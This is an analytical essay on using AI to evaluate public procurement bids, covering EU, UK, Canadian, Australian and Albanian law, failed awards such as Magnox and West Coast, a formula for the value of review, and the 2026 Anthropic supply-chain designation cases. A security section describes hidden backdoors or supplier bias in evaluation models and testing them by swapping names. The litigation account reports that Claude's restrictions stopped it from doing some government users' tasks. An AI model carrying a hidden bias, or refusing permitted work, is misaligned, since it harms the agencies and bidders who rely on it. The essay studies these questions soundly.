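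Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but a company that loses a €400 million contract can't use it. Only an identifiable living person holds the right, and the regulation doesn't cover data about companies as such. A consultant who bids as a sole trader might be able to use Article 22. So might an engineer whom a tool rejects by name as unqualified, if the consequences for the engineer are serious enough.

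Article 22 of the GDPR protects only people, so companies can use its case law only by analogy. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a contract award would still be automated if the official who signed it simply followed a model's score. Italy's Article 30 is important partly because it gives companies a version of the protection in Article 22.

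Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act treats bid evaluation as high-risk, which would trigger duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. Osborne Clarke writes that the Act classifies public procurement as a high-risk use. Sanchez-Graells, in *Where does the proposed EU AI Act place procurement?*, concluded that the original 2021 proposal did not, and that it left AI in procurement to voluntary codes of conduct.

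The final Act supports Sanchez-Graells. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, public benefits, policing and the courts, but not the evaluation of bids. Osborne Clarke may have been thinking of governments that buy high-risk AI systems, since it then mentions the EU's standard contract clauses for such purchases. A procurement tool that assesses individual workers could perhaps fall under the employment category, but such a tool would be unusual. Oddly, a city that uses AI to screen applicants for a clerical job therefore takes on much heavier duties than a ministry that uses it to rank bids for a motorway.

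### The proposed EU regulation

On September 9, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the three main procurement directives with one regulation that would apply directly in every member state. It would automate much of the work around an award. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, a new digital marketplace would let buyers check automatically whether companies are eligible, and a risk-scoring tool called Arachne+ would help them detect fraud and conflicts of interest. The document doesn't mention AI that evaluates bids.

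For recurring purchases, one procedure would have companies join a pool, and the buyer could select at random whom to invite if too many came forward, as Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* explains. In a leaked draft, an algorithm would pick the five companies to invite. *Turning point in public procurement law* (2026), from the German law firm Noerr, objects that this is hard to reconcile with the aims of procurement law. The objection is fair on quality, since the best supplier may not get to compete. But a lottery at least treats the companies equally, and anyone can understand why a company missed out, which isn't true of a model that ranks them on grounds nobody can check.

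At the same time, the proposal would probably make awards depend more on judgment. A leaked version of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* notes that price-only awards remain common. The proposal would require quality to count for at least 30 percent of the total score, or 50 percent in labor-intensive contracts, unless the buyer secures quality another way, such as through the specifications. Buyers could also negotiate in every procedure. Officials who now just compare prices would have to judge how good each bidder's plan is, and some will surely ask a language model.

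Jones Day (2026) considers adoption of the draft unlikely before late 2027, and the rules would apply only two years after entering into force. Noerr adds that the draft does not change the separate directive on defense procurement, so it would not settle the question for many of the most sensitive contracts.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, doesn't mention AI. It requires the buyer to award the contract to the most advantageous tender under the published criteria. Before signing, the buyer must normally send every company whose bid it assessed a summary that explains the scores, and then wait eight working days. A company can enforce these duties in court.

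The official guidance on AI in procurement is mostly about bidders rather than officials. As Malik explains in *Use of AI in public tenders*, a government note of March 2024 covers bidders' disclosure of their use of AI and controls to keep confidential government information out of AI training. For officials' own use, the government's general AI guidance calls for meaningful human control at the right stages, but a losing bidder can sue only over a breach of the Act, not of guidance. The law firm Ward Hadaway advises buyers to record where they used AI, the rationale for the decision and the human oversight. This is sensible because a buyer that accepted an AI's mark of 3 out of 5 may have to explain to a judge why the bid didn't deserve a 4.

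Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment that places each system at one of four levels. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

It is less clear whether the directive covers procurement. It binds federal departments, not provinces or cities, and applies to systems that make or assist administrative decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A contract award arguably fits that description, although the Treasury Board seems to have written the directive mainly for services such as visas and benefits.

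Even if the directive applies, the level depends on how the decision affects those concerned and how easily the department can reverse those effects, not on how much it spends. A department could reason that a losing company suffers a moderate, temporary setback and can bid again next year. A $400 million award might then be assigned a level that allows full automation. The US budget office's definition of high-impact AI has a similar weakness.

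### Australia and the need for a mental process

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian appeals court had to decide whether a letter from the tax office contained a decision. Pintarich owed tax and interest, and the tax office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then demanded more interest, explaining that an officer had entered information into a system that produced standard letters and had not checked the letter before it went out.

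Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was the outward act, but no official had concluded that Pintarich should be free of the remaining interest, so the tax office had made no such decision.

Justice Kerr dissented and warned that a legal concept of "decision" that depends on human thought would not last as automated systems spread. On this view, people who receive a formal letter from the government should be able to rely on it, whatever an official did or didn't think.

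*Pintarich* supports human decision-making less strongly than it first appears, because the government was the party that benefited. If the same rule governed contracts, an agency could disown its software's announcement of a winner, and the company would bear the loss if it had already hired staff. A losing bidder might also be unable to challenge the result, because a court could find that there was no decision to review. The Australian test is also less demanding than the US requirement of independent judgment, because the mental process it requires can be very brief.

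The judgment's direct reach is limited because it interpreted a tax statute, whereas Australian agencies often award contracts under their general power to contract. A 2018 law also gives companies a separate way to complain about breaches of the procurement rules. Parliament can also remove the need for a mental process. Migration and social security statutes, for example, treat certain computer decisions as decisions of the responsible official. A machine could therefore probably decide a contract award in Australia if Parliament clearly allowed it.

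### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of the new cabinet, in charge of overseeing all public procurement. He treated human judgment as the problem, describing Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favoritism and promising tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025).

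If software chose the winner of a tender, companies could still bribe the people around it. Someone has to write the specification, set the criteria, select the model and give it instructions, and a company that used to bribe an evaluator could bribe one of them instead. The bribe might even have a larger effect, because one change to the instructions could affect every tender. The argument that software should choose because officials can sell their decisions and software can't take bribes leaves these people out. Whether automation does reduce corruption is also partly a question of evidence, and other countries have more of it.

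Diella has less legal standing than its title suggests. The EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute, gives that title as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence. But Albania's constitution limits ministerial office to those who could sit in parliament, which a program can't, and the president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. A person therefore still answers in law for whatever Diella does. Opposition politicians attacked the appointment as unconstitutional. Diella told parliament on September 18, 2025, that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

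Other people may write Diella's speeches, according to the German broadcaster DW, which covered a lawsuit over Diella's appearance. The face and voice belong to an actor named Bisha, who sometimes worried about what the digital double would say. Diella began as a chatbot that the state's IT agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) recounts in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

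There is no clear public evidence that Diella has ever decided a tender. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the government's press agency, MIA, quotes the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as aiming to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported in October that its use would start that autumn. Whichever date is right, AI had apparently not entered the tender process a year after Albania appointed Diella as the minister to run it.

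In November 2026 Diella presented a new model of centralized purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, for the new system. So far Diella's documented role in procurement has been to present the government's policy, and officials presumably still choose the winners.

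The agency that developed Diella has come under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026). *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls the project a cover for embezzlement, but no court is known to have upheld that accusation. No public evidence suggests that anyone tampered with Diella's output, and the case can't show how an AI would perform if it actually chose the winners. It does show that immunity to bribes is not enough, because Albanians who trusted Diella with tenders would also have to trust the agency that built it and would need some way to check the results.

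## What a wrong award costs

A budget official could defend human decision-making on financial grounds alone. A wrong award on a large contract is expensive and hard to undo, so even a slow and costly human check pays for itself. An agency should spend a few weeks of officials' time if doing so might save $30 million.

However large the losses, the check is worth its cost only if it catches enough mistakes and causes few enough new ones.

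### Six kinds of loss

An agency can get an award wrong by choosing the company that offers worse value, or by breaking the rules of the competition so badly that it can't defend the result. An unlawful award may still go to the best company, and a lawful one may go to a poor company. These mistakes can cause six kinds of loss:

- The agency overpays. At White Sands, it would have overpaid by $29.4 million, the price difference, if the winner's extra quality was worth nothing.
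- The winner performs poorly, because it promised too much or the evaluators misjudged it.
- The work starts late, and the agency has to keep using whatever it meant to replace.
- The government compensates companies that lost unfairly or that prepared for work they never got.
- The agency reruns the competition, and the companies have to pay for new bids too.
- The agency becomes dependent on one supplier, which can then charge more or improve less because switching is difficult.

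Poor performance is the hardest of these to blame on the award. *The InterCity East Coast Passenger Rail Franchise*, a report by the UK's National Audit Office, describes a train operator that was at high risk of failure by January 2009. The transport department had not tested the bids against a recession, because forecasts made one look very unlikely. It refused to renegotiate, and the contract ended early. The department may have chosen the wrong company or just been unlucky.

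### The Magnox nuclear clean-up

In the Magnox case, a court found that the wrong bidder had won. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) wanted one contractor to manage the clean-up of ten old nuclear power stations and two research sites for 14 years, at an estimated cost of up to £6.2 billion. Four groups of companies submitted final bids, which evaluators judged against more than 700 criteria. Cavendish Fluor Partnership won in March 2014 with 86.48 percent, and Reactor Site Solutions came second with 85.42 percent, according to the National Audit Office's *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority’s Magnox contract* (2017).

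Energy Solutions, a partner in the losing group, Reactor Site Solutions, sued. In *Energysolutions EU Ltd v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority*, the High Court judge, Fraser (2016), found that the winner had failed two pass-or-fail requirements and should have been disqualified. The evaluators had realized this and given it scores just high enough to keep it in the competition. The judge called this "fudging", meaning that they chose an outcome and manipulated the evaluation to reach it. They had also marked Reactor Site Solutions down for an omission that they overlooked in the winner's bid. With the scores corrected, Reactor Site Solutions would have won by 91.48 percent to 85.56 percent.

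The NDA settled for £97.3 million with the two losing partners, which should have been given the work. The National Audit Office put the cost to taxpayers at upwards of £122 million, including the settlement, £13.8 million for advisers and £10.8 million for staff time. Ending the contract nine years early cost about £20 million more, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress report* (2020). The public paid a total of £143 million in fees to the company that managed the work.

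Choosing a different company would not have prevented most of the much larger rise in the clean-up bill. The winner had bid £3.8 billion, and by 2019 the NDA expected to spend between £6.9 billion and £8.7 billion. The NDA had a poor understanding of its own sites and had told every bidder to use the same key assumptions about them, so another winner would have found much of the same extra waste and asbestos. The government said it ended the contract because the work it had advertised did not match the work the sites needed, and no review of the scores would have fixed that mismatch.

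Two internal audits and four outside reviews rated this competition green or amber-green, but none examined whether the bid evaluation followed procurement law. The NDA's lawyers compared the scores with the evaluators' comments and knew of no reason not to appoint the winner, provided the evaluators acted on the lawyers' advice.

### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport announced that First Group would take over the trains between London and Glasgow from Virgin. Both companies had offered to pay the government for the right to run the trains. First Group's offer was worth £5.5 billion, £600 million more than Virgin's, but it relied on faster growth in passenger numbers. To protect taxpayers if the winner defaulted, the department required the winner's parent company to provide a loan. Riskier bids required larger loans.

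The department had no tool to calculate the loan when it invited bids. It reused a model that its staff had built for another purpose, without any extra quality checks, the National Audit Office found in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012). The model used 2010 prices, so it left out inflation. The department calculated a loan of £252 million for First Group, but with inflation the figure would have been about £355 million.

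The model had understated the risk to taxpayers, and a committee of officials then adjusted its results, believing it had the discretion to do so. The committee treated the two companies unequally. It cut First Group's figure to £190 million, partly to allow for £10 million of equity in the bid, but asked Virgin for £40 million, although the department's calculations showed that Virgin didn't need a loan. The department's lawyers later questioned whether the committee had this discretion, but nobody passed their concerns on to ministers.

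Virgin sued the day before the department was due to sign. While preparing its defense, the department hired the accounting firm PwC, whose work exposed the error. The department cancelled the award in October. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the direct cost at £50 million or more, most of it compensation to bidders (UK Parliament, *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, 2013). *Taxpayer hit for £6m more in rail bid fiasco* (Sherman, 2012) gave a running total of £55 million.

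The department had spent only £1.9 million running the competition, and saved money by not hiring outside financial advisers. With hindsight, a £1 million check would have been worth buying if it had more than a 2 percent chance of preventing a £50 million loss.

### The Air Force tanker

In February 2008 the US Air Force chose Northrop Grumman over Boeing to supply aircraft that refuel other planes in flight. The contract covered up to 179 aircraft and was worth about $35 billion, according to the Air Force's *AF officials comment on GAO tanker bid decision*. Boeing protested, and GAO upheld the protest in June after a five-day hearing.

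In *Air Force Procurement*, GAO's deputy general counsel explained the errors to Congress (Gordon, 2008). The Air Force had ranked its requirements by importance, but the record did not show that it had applied this ranking when it compared the bids. It gave Northrop Grumman credit for exceeding a target, although the solicitation ruled out such credit. It told Boeing that its aircraft fully met another target, then changed its mind without telling the company. It used a simulation model to increase its estimate of Boeing's engineering costs, but based the simulation on cost growth across whole weapons programs, which might not predict engineering costs.

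GAO saw no evidence of intentional wrongdoing and took no view on which aircraft was better. The main loss was time. The oldest tankers in the fleet were already 46 years old on average. The Pentagon later cancelled the competition and started again, and Boeing won the new contract in 2011, three years after the original award.

### The JEDI cloud contract

The Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion, was for cloud computing on classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon invited bids in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in 2019, according to *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Amazon challenged the award. The Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021, two months after a court refused to dismiss Amazon's case, according to PilieroMazza's *DOD Cancels $10 Billion JEDI Contract,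 Takes New Direction on Cloud Procurement*.

The Pentagon did not admit any mistake in the evaluation. The Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* attributes the cancellation to changing needs and advances in the industry, and acknowledges that the military still lacked cloud services it needed at all three levels of classification. The Pentagon planned to split the replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among several suppliers, but postponed the award from April to December 2022, according to ITPro's *Pentagon delays awarding JWCC contract until December*.

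JEDI is poor evidence about the cost of choosing the wrong company, because no court gave a final ruling on whether Microsoft should have won. It is more useful as evidence about dependence on one supplier. The Pentagon's acting chief information officer, quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, said that several clouds would serve the military in a way that JEDI's single-supplier structure "simply cannot do". But officials chose that structure before any company bid, so a person who reviewed only the evaluation could not have changed it.

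### What the four cases prove

These cases show that a failed award can cost more than £100 million or delay essential equipment for years. They are weaker evidence of the cost of buying from a worse supplier, because Magnox is the only case in which anyone established that the wrong company had won. In the other three, the government paid because it could not defend its choice or no longer wanted it.

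The British compensation figures are also a poor guide to what a wrong award costs in the United States. Energy Solutions could sue for the fees it would have earned, but a company that wins a US protest can normally recover only what it spent on its bid and the protest. Delay and the cost of a new competition probably matter more than compensation in the United States.

The cases are weak evidence that people should make the decision, since people led all four competitions. Software could have caught some of their mistakes, such as marking down one company but not the other for the same omission, so someone who wanted to automate awards could cite the same cases.

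We know about these competitions because they failed, so they can't show how often human-led awards go wrong. They also can't show whether an AI evaluator would have done better, because none of them used one. The misuse of models in the tanker and West Coast competitions does show that officials can rely on a calculation without asking whether it suits the purpose.

Applying the rules strictly isn't always best for the taxpayer either. Some of the Magnox requirements excluded a bid for missing details such as graphics. Software would have disqualified Cavendish Fluor, as the law required. If the only other bid had been bad, the public would have paid for it because of a missing graphic.

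### When a review pays for itself

Hindsight makes every skipped check look foolish. Before an award, the agency doesn't know whether its choice is wrong, and a reviewer may replace a good choice with a bad one. A review pays for itself if

(p × q − (1 − p) × f) × L

is more than the cost of the review and of the delay it causes. Here p is the chance that the unreviewed choice is wrong, q is the share of wrong choices that the review corrects, f is the share of right choices that it spoils, and L is the loss from a wrong award.

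Suppose L is $29.4 million, as at White Sands, and assume that p is 5 percent, q is 30 percent and f is 0.5 percent. Out of 1,000 such awards, 50 would start out wrong, and the review would correct 15 of them. It would also change about 5 of the 950 right awards to wrong ones. The net gain is about 10 right awards per 1,000, which makes the review worth about $301,000 per award.

This pays for a thorough review of limited length. Five people working on it for four weeks at $100 an hour cost $80,000. If each week of delay costs the Army another $50,000, the total is $280,000 and the review barely breaks even.

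The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Unreviewed choice is wrong (p) | Wrong choices corrected (q) | Right choices spoiled (f) | Value of the review, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.5% | $301,000 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5% | $1,646,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | $7,000 |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | −$118,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.5% | −$57,000 |

With p at 5 percent and q at 30 percent, review does more harm than good, even if it is free, once reviewers spoil more than about 1.6 percent of right choices. Review can also become harmful when the tool improves. If only 1 percent of the tool's choices are wrong, reviewers who were useful before now do more harm than good unless they also override it less often.

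A larger L increases both the benefit of a good review and the harm of a bad one. So the amount of money at stake doesn't by itself show that large awards need a human check; the argument also needs measured values of q and f.

The formula also simplifies the stakes by using a single L. In a close competition, the second-best bid is almost as good as the best, so choosing it by mistake wastes little. But a small error is also more likely to change the winner, and the loser has a better chance of overturning the award. Only 1.06 percentage points separated the two leading Magnox bids. In such cases, reviewers should probably spend their time checking whether the evaluation followed the rules rather than reconsidering which bid is slightly better.

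A more basic limit is that p has a clear meaning only where a choice can be wrong, as when it rests on a false weakness, a misapplied weight or a model that leaves out inflation. The financial argument can therefore justify checking the facts and arithmetic behind a tradeoff, but not having a person make the tradeoff itself. The case for that still rests on accountability.

The formula also doesn't require the reviewer to be human. A second AI model, an automated test or an outside accountant has a q and an f too, and might cost less. The best financial case for a person is that they may catch mistakes that software misses, especially if the second model is similar enough to the first to miss the same ones. An agency could use both, with software to compare every mark against the criteria and a person to ask whether the tool suits the job at all, which would have been the useful question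 in the West Coast competition.

### Contract value as a trigger

Governments already use a contract's value to determine who must make the award. The Air Force's *Source Selection Team Roles and Responsibilities* sets thresholds at $10 million and $100 million. For ordinary purchases under its formal procedures, the source selection authority (SSA) is the contracting officer below $100 million and someone one level higher at $100 million or more. On major programs, the SSA is a more senior official both below and above $100 million. That official may delegate the role to the contracting officer below $100 million, but only to someone at least one level above the contracting officer at $100 million or more.

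A threshold like this is easy to apply, and losses usually grow with the size of the contract. The West Coast case gives some support for senior involvement. The Public Accounts Committee found that the team had no senior civil servant and that nobody was in charge for three months. The department's top official could not see the details because the department had decided to keep the bidders anonymous.

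The NDA's board, its parent department and the Treasury all approved the Magnox award. Seniority gives people the power to stop an award, but it doesn't help them find its flaws.

A more serious objection is that a threshold applies to each contract separately, while a single tool may evaluate thousands of them. Suppose an agency uses AI to choose suppliers for 20,000 purchases of $50,000 each, and a fault makes it overpay by $10,000 on 5 percent of them. The agency loses $10 million, about a third of the price difference at White Sands, but no single purchase comes near the Air Force's thresholds. A losing company is also unlikely to expose the fault, because a protest could easily cost more than the profit on the contract.

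Human buyers also make mistakes on small purchases, but a hundred buyers are unlikely to make the same one. Doubts about one evaluation can also spread to others. After cancelling the West Coast award, the department paused three other rail competitions while it investigated.

The financial case for having a person decide is weak for small purchases. With the same assumed p, q and f, and a loss of $10,000, a review is worth $102.50 per purchase. If each review takes an hour of a reviewer's time at $100, it barely pays for itself, and reviewing all 20,000 purchases would cost $2 million.

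Reviewing a random sample is much cheaper. If reviewers recognize only 30 percent of the bad purchases they see, a sample of 100 still has a 78 percent chance of exposing at least one. A sample of 300 has a 99 percent chance and costs $30,000. The agency can then look for the cause and correct the tool for all later purchases, which may never happen if a reviewer just fixes one purchase at a time.

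Sampling doesn't work for a contract that the agency awards once in a decade, because there are no similar decisions to sample. The agency has to check that award individually, and that need is a better reason for a value threshold than the amount of money alone. For a tool that handles many purchases, the agency could apply the same $100 million threshold to the purchases' combined value. The tool in the example evaluates $1 billion of purchases, so it would need testing before use and regular sampling afterwards, even though each purchase is small.

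## National security as a reason for human decision

In a defense contract, money may be the smaller part of the loss. If the Army buys the wrong radio, soldiers may lose contact with each other under fire, and no later settlement makes up for that. The case for a human decision can therefore rest on security as well as cost:

1. Some facts that ought to affect the award are classified or don't appear in any bid.
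2. Hostile states have reason to influence whoever, or whatever, evaluates the bids.
3. One award can determine which suppliers still exist in ten years.
4. Outsiders review security awards less, so more depends on the first decision.
5. So a person should make that decision.

All four premises are plausible. But each supports a human decision only if a secure, well-tested tool couldn't meet the same need.

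### Secret and missing facts

Suppose two companies offer radios to the Army, and intelligence officers suspect that one of them buys chips from a firm that a foreign spy service controls. That company's proposal won't mention this, so software that reads only the proposals will miss it, as will an evaluator without a security clearance.

The problem here is access to classified information, which agencies can also give to software. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A model on a classified network could check every subcontractor in a bid against years of intelligence reports, which few evaluation boards would have time to do.

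People have an advantage when a relevant fact hasn't been written down. A source selection authority (SSA) may have heard from a commander, for example, that the radios being bought will go to the Arctic. But the SSA may judge proposals only on the published factors, so private knowledge is of limited use once the competition is open. An SSA who marked down a company for suspect chips on grounds outside those factors would be breaking the rules, even if the intelligence was good. The agency would have to amend the solicitation or use its separate powers to exclude a dangerous supplier. Those powers do require a decision by a named official.

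### An evaluator worth corrupting

A hostile state that wants a weak supplier to win can bribe, blackmail or recruit an official. Companies have already influenced senior officials. In 2004 a court sentenced Darleen Druyun, a former Air Force procurement chief, to nine months in prison. Druyun had negotiated a job with Boeing while handling its contracts, and she admitted favoring the company.

Using software to evaluate bids removes the risk that a supplier will sway the evaluator with a job offer, but someone can tamper with the software. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a March 2026 memo that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He was writing about models used in military operations, but a hidden preference for one supplier might be even harder to notice in a model that rates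 bids, because a biased rating looks much like a fair one. The Pentagon later conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to any model an evaluation board uses.

Testing reduces the risk, though testers may never try the phrase that triggers a backdoor. Before a new Claude model is used on defense systems, the department and outside cloud providers test it on realistic prompts and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and the model can't change by itself afterwards. An agency could test an evaluation tool similarly, for instance by swapping the company names in old proposals to see whether the ratings change.

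As with Albania's Diella, tampering with one model could affect every competition that uses it. The best protection is to require an attacker to corrupt both the model and an official. Suppose a hostile state has a 1 percent chance of corrupting the model and an independent 1 percent chance of corrupting the SSA, and either one, if uncorrupted, would expose the other. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.01 percent. If the SSA reads only the model's summaries, the chance rises to about 1 percent, because an attacker who controls the model also controls what the SSA knows.

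The threat of foreign influence is therefore a good reason to have a person check the bids independently of the software, but not to rely on a person alone.

### Who will be left to bid

A 2022 Defense Department report found that the number of large aerospace and defense contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. When so few companies remain, losing one competition can drive a supplier out of a market.

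Suppose the Navy can buy all its engines from one company for $2 billion, or split the order between two for $2.3 billion. The extra $300 million keeps the second company in business. If that company closed, the remaining one might charge 10 percent more on $5 billion of later orders, adding $500 million. On price alone, splitting the order is worthwhile if the chance of that increase is above 60 percent.

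A model can do this calculation and may estimate the odds better than officials do. But a second factory is also valuable in a war, when an enemy may bomb the first or the Navy may need twice as many engines. Someone has to decide how much the public should pay for that insurance, and past data won't determine the amount. Under the argument from accountability, a person must make this kind of decision, so the future of the supplier base is the best of the four security reasons for human judgment.

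The national security argument for keeping a second supplier applies mostly before the bids arrive. Officials decide how many companies will share the work when they plan the purchase, as they did with the JEDI cloud contract. If the solicitation doesn't include preserving a second supplier as a consideration, the source selection authority can't add it when comparing proposals.

### Less outside review

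A company that loses a defense award often has fewer ways to challenge it, especially if the award is an order under an existing contract. The Defense Department is also exempt from the budget office's rules on AI. Judges are also cautious about intervening. In April 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion from defense work and warned against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

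But outsiders do review some security awards closely, as GAO did with the Defense Intelligence Agency's order for intelligence analysis.

Weak judicial review leaves mistakes uncorrected whether a person or a machine made them. That supports a second check inside the agency, by another official, an inspector general or a separate tool. The case for a human decision gets more support from the reason judges defer to national-security officials, which is that Congress has given those officials the responsibility and they are supposed to have the expertise. If an official merely signed what a model produced, nobody exercised the judgment to which the court is deferring.

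### The power to exclude a supplier

Two statutes let officials exclude a technology supplier on security grounds. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the Defense Department. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers executive agencies generally.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense | The head of the agency |
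| Type of risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate covered information technology |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the kinds of exclusion the finding covers |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, explaining which milder measures the Secretary considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond |
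| Court review | Possible, unless the Secretary has used a power to limit disclosure | Only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days |

The Secretary must also consult procurement officials under section 3252, and the department's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The agency head may delay notice to the supplier under section 4713 if national security urgently requires it.

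Under either law, an official could use software to find suspicious suppliers, but the official must personally decide that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work.

### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth used both powers against Anthropic. People made the decision at every stage, so the case is a good test of what a named human decision-maker adds.

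The dispute began over contract terms. In July 2025 the department, which the court papers call the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated AI surveillance. The department held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

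On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, that military contractors could no longer do any business with it, and that the decision was final.

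The supporting documents came afterwards. Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic for the department, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the section 3252 designation on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief that it did not receive one determination, dated March 3, until March 19.

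Anthropic sued in two courts because the statutes have different routes for review. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. Lin reasoned that the statute is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. Nothing in the record discussed less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not reach or change a model once the department had deployed it. By then the department no longer relied on the danger of tampering with deployed models and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish the company for criticizing the government, in violation of the First Amendment.

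The department conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to ban all business between Anthropic and military contractors. It had already told the court that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under section 4713. A 2–1 majority found "ample support" for the exclusion. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The majority held that prompt notice after the decision was enough, and that the department had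 acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The courts disagreed partly because "any person" is much broader than "adversary", but they also saw the facts differently. Lin gave little weight to refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and noted that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. In Lin's account, the dispute over the overseas operation amounted to an executive's question to another contractor, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object.

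Outside opinion is divided too. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead of a rarely used statute. The appeals court's broad reading of that statute could make contractors more careful about airing disputes in public, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

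On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former defense secretary Leon Panetta and other former security officials support the request. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the exclusion under section 4713 stands, although Lin ruled against the designation under section 3252.

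### What the named decider guaranteed

Because the statutes required Hegseth to decide, Anthropic knew whose decision to challenge, and judges had written findings to examine. They could also compare those findings with Hegseth's public statements, which was important to Lin's conclusion that the official reasons were a pretext. A model's output would have had no similar history of statements and motives behind it, although the instructions officials gave the model might have been just as revealing.

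The requirement did not ensure that anyone weighed the evidence first. Hegseth announced a final decision before Michael had written the risk memo. It also did not ensure independent advice, since Michael was still negotiating with the company he was assessing. Simple software could have flagged that the assessment came from the wrong official and that the notices to Congress left out the required discussion of alternatives.

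The appeals court's ruling doesn't remove these doubts, because it found only that Hegseth had acted within the law. A person can hold the authority and give reasons without weighing the decision much, like an SSA who signs after ten minutes. Hegseth's public statements made the sequence visible, whereas there is usually no evidence of an SSA's haste.

The case also shows how far one decision can affect a supplier. Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue if the restrictions took full effect. One of its partners switched to a competitor's model for a non-defense contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

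### When delay is the greater danger

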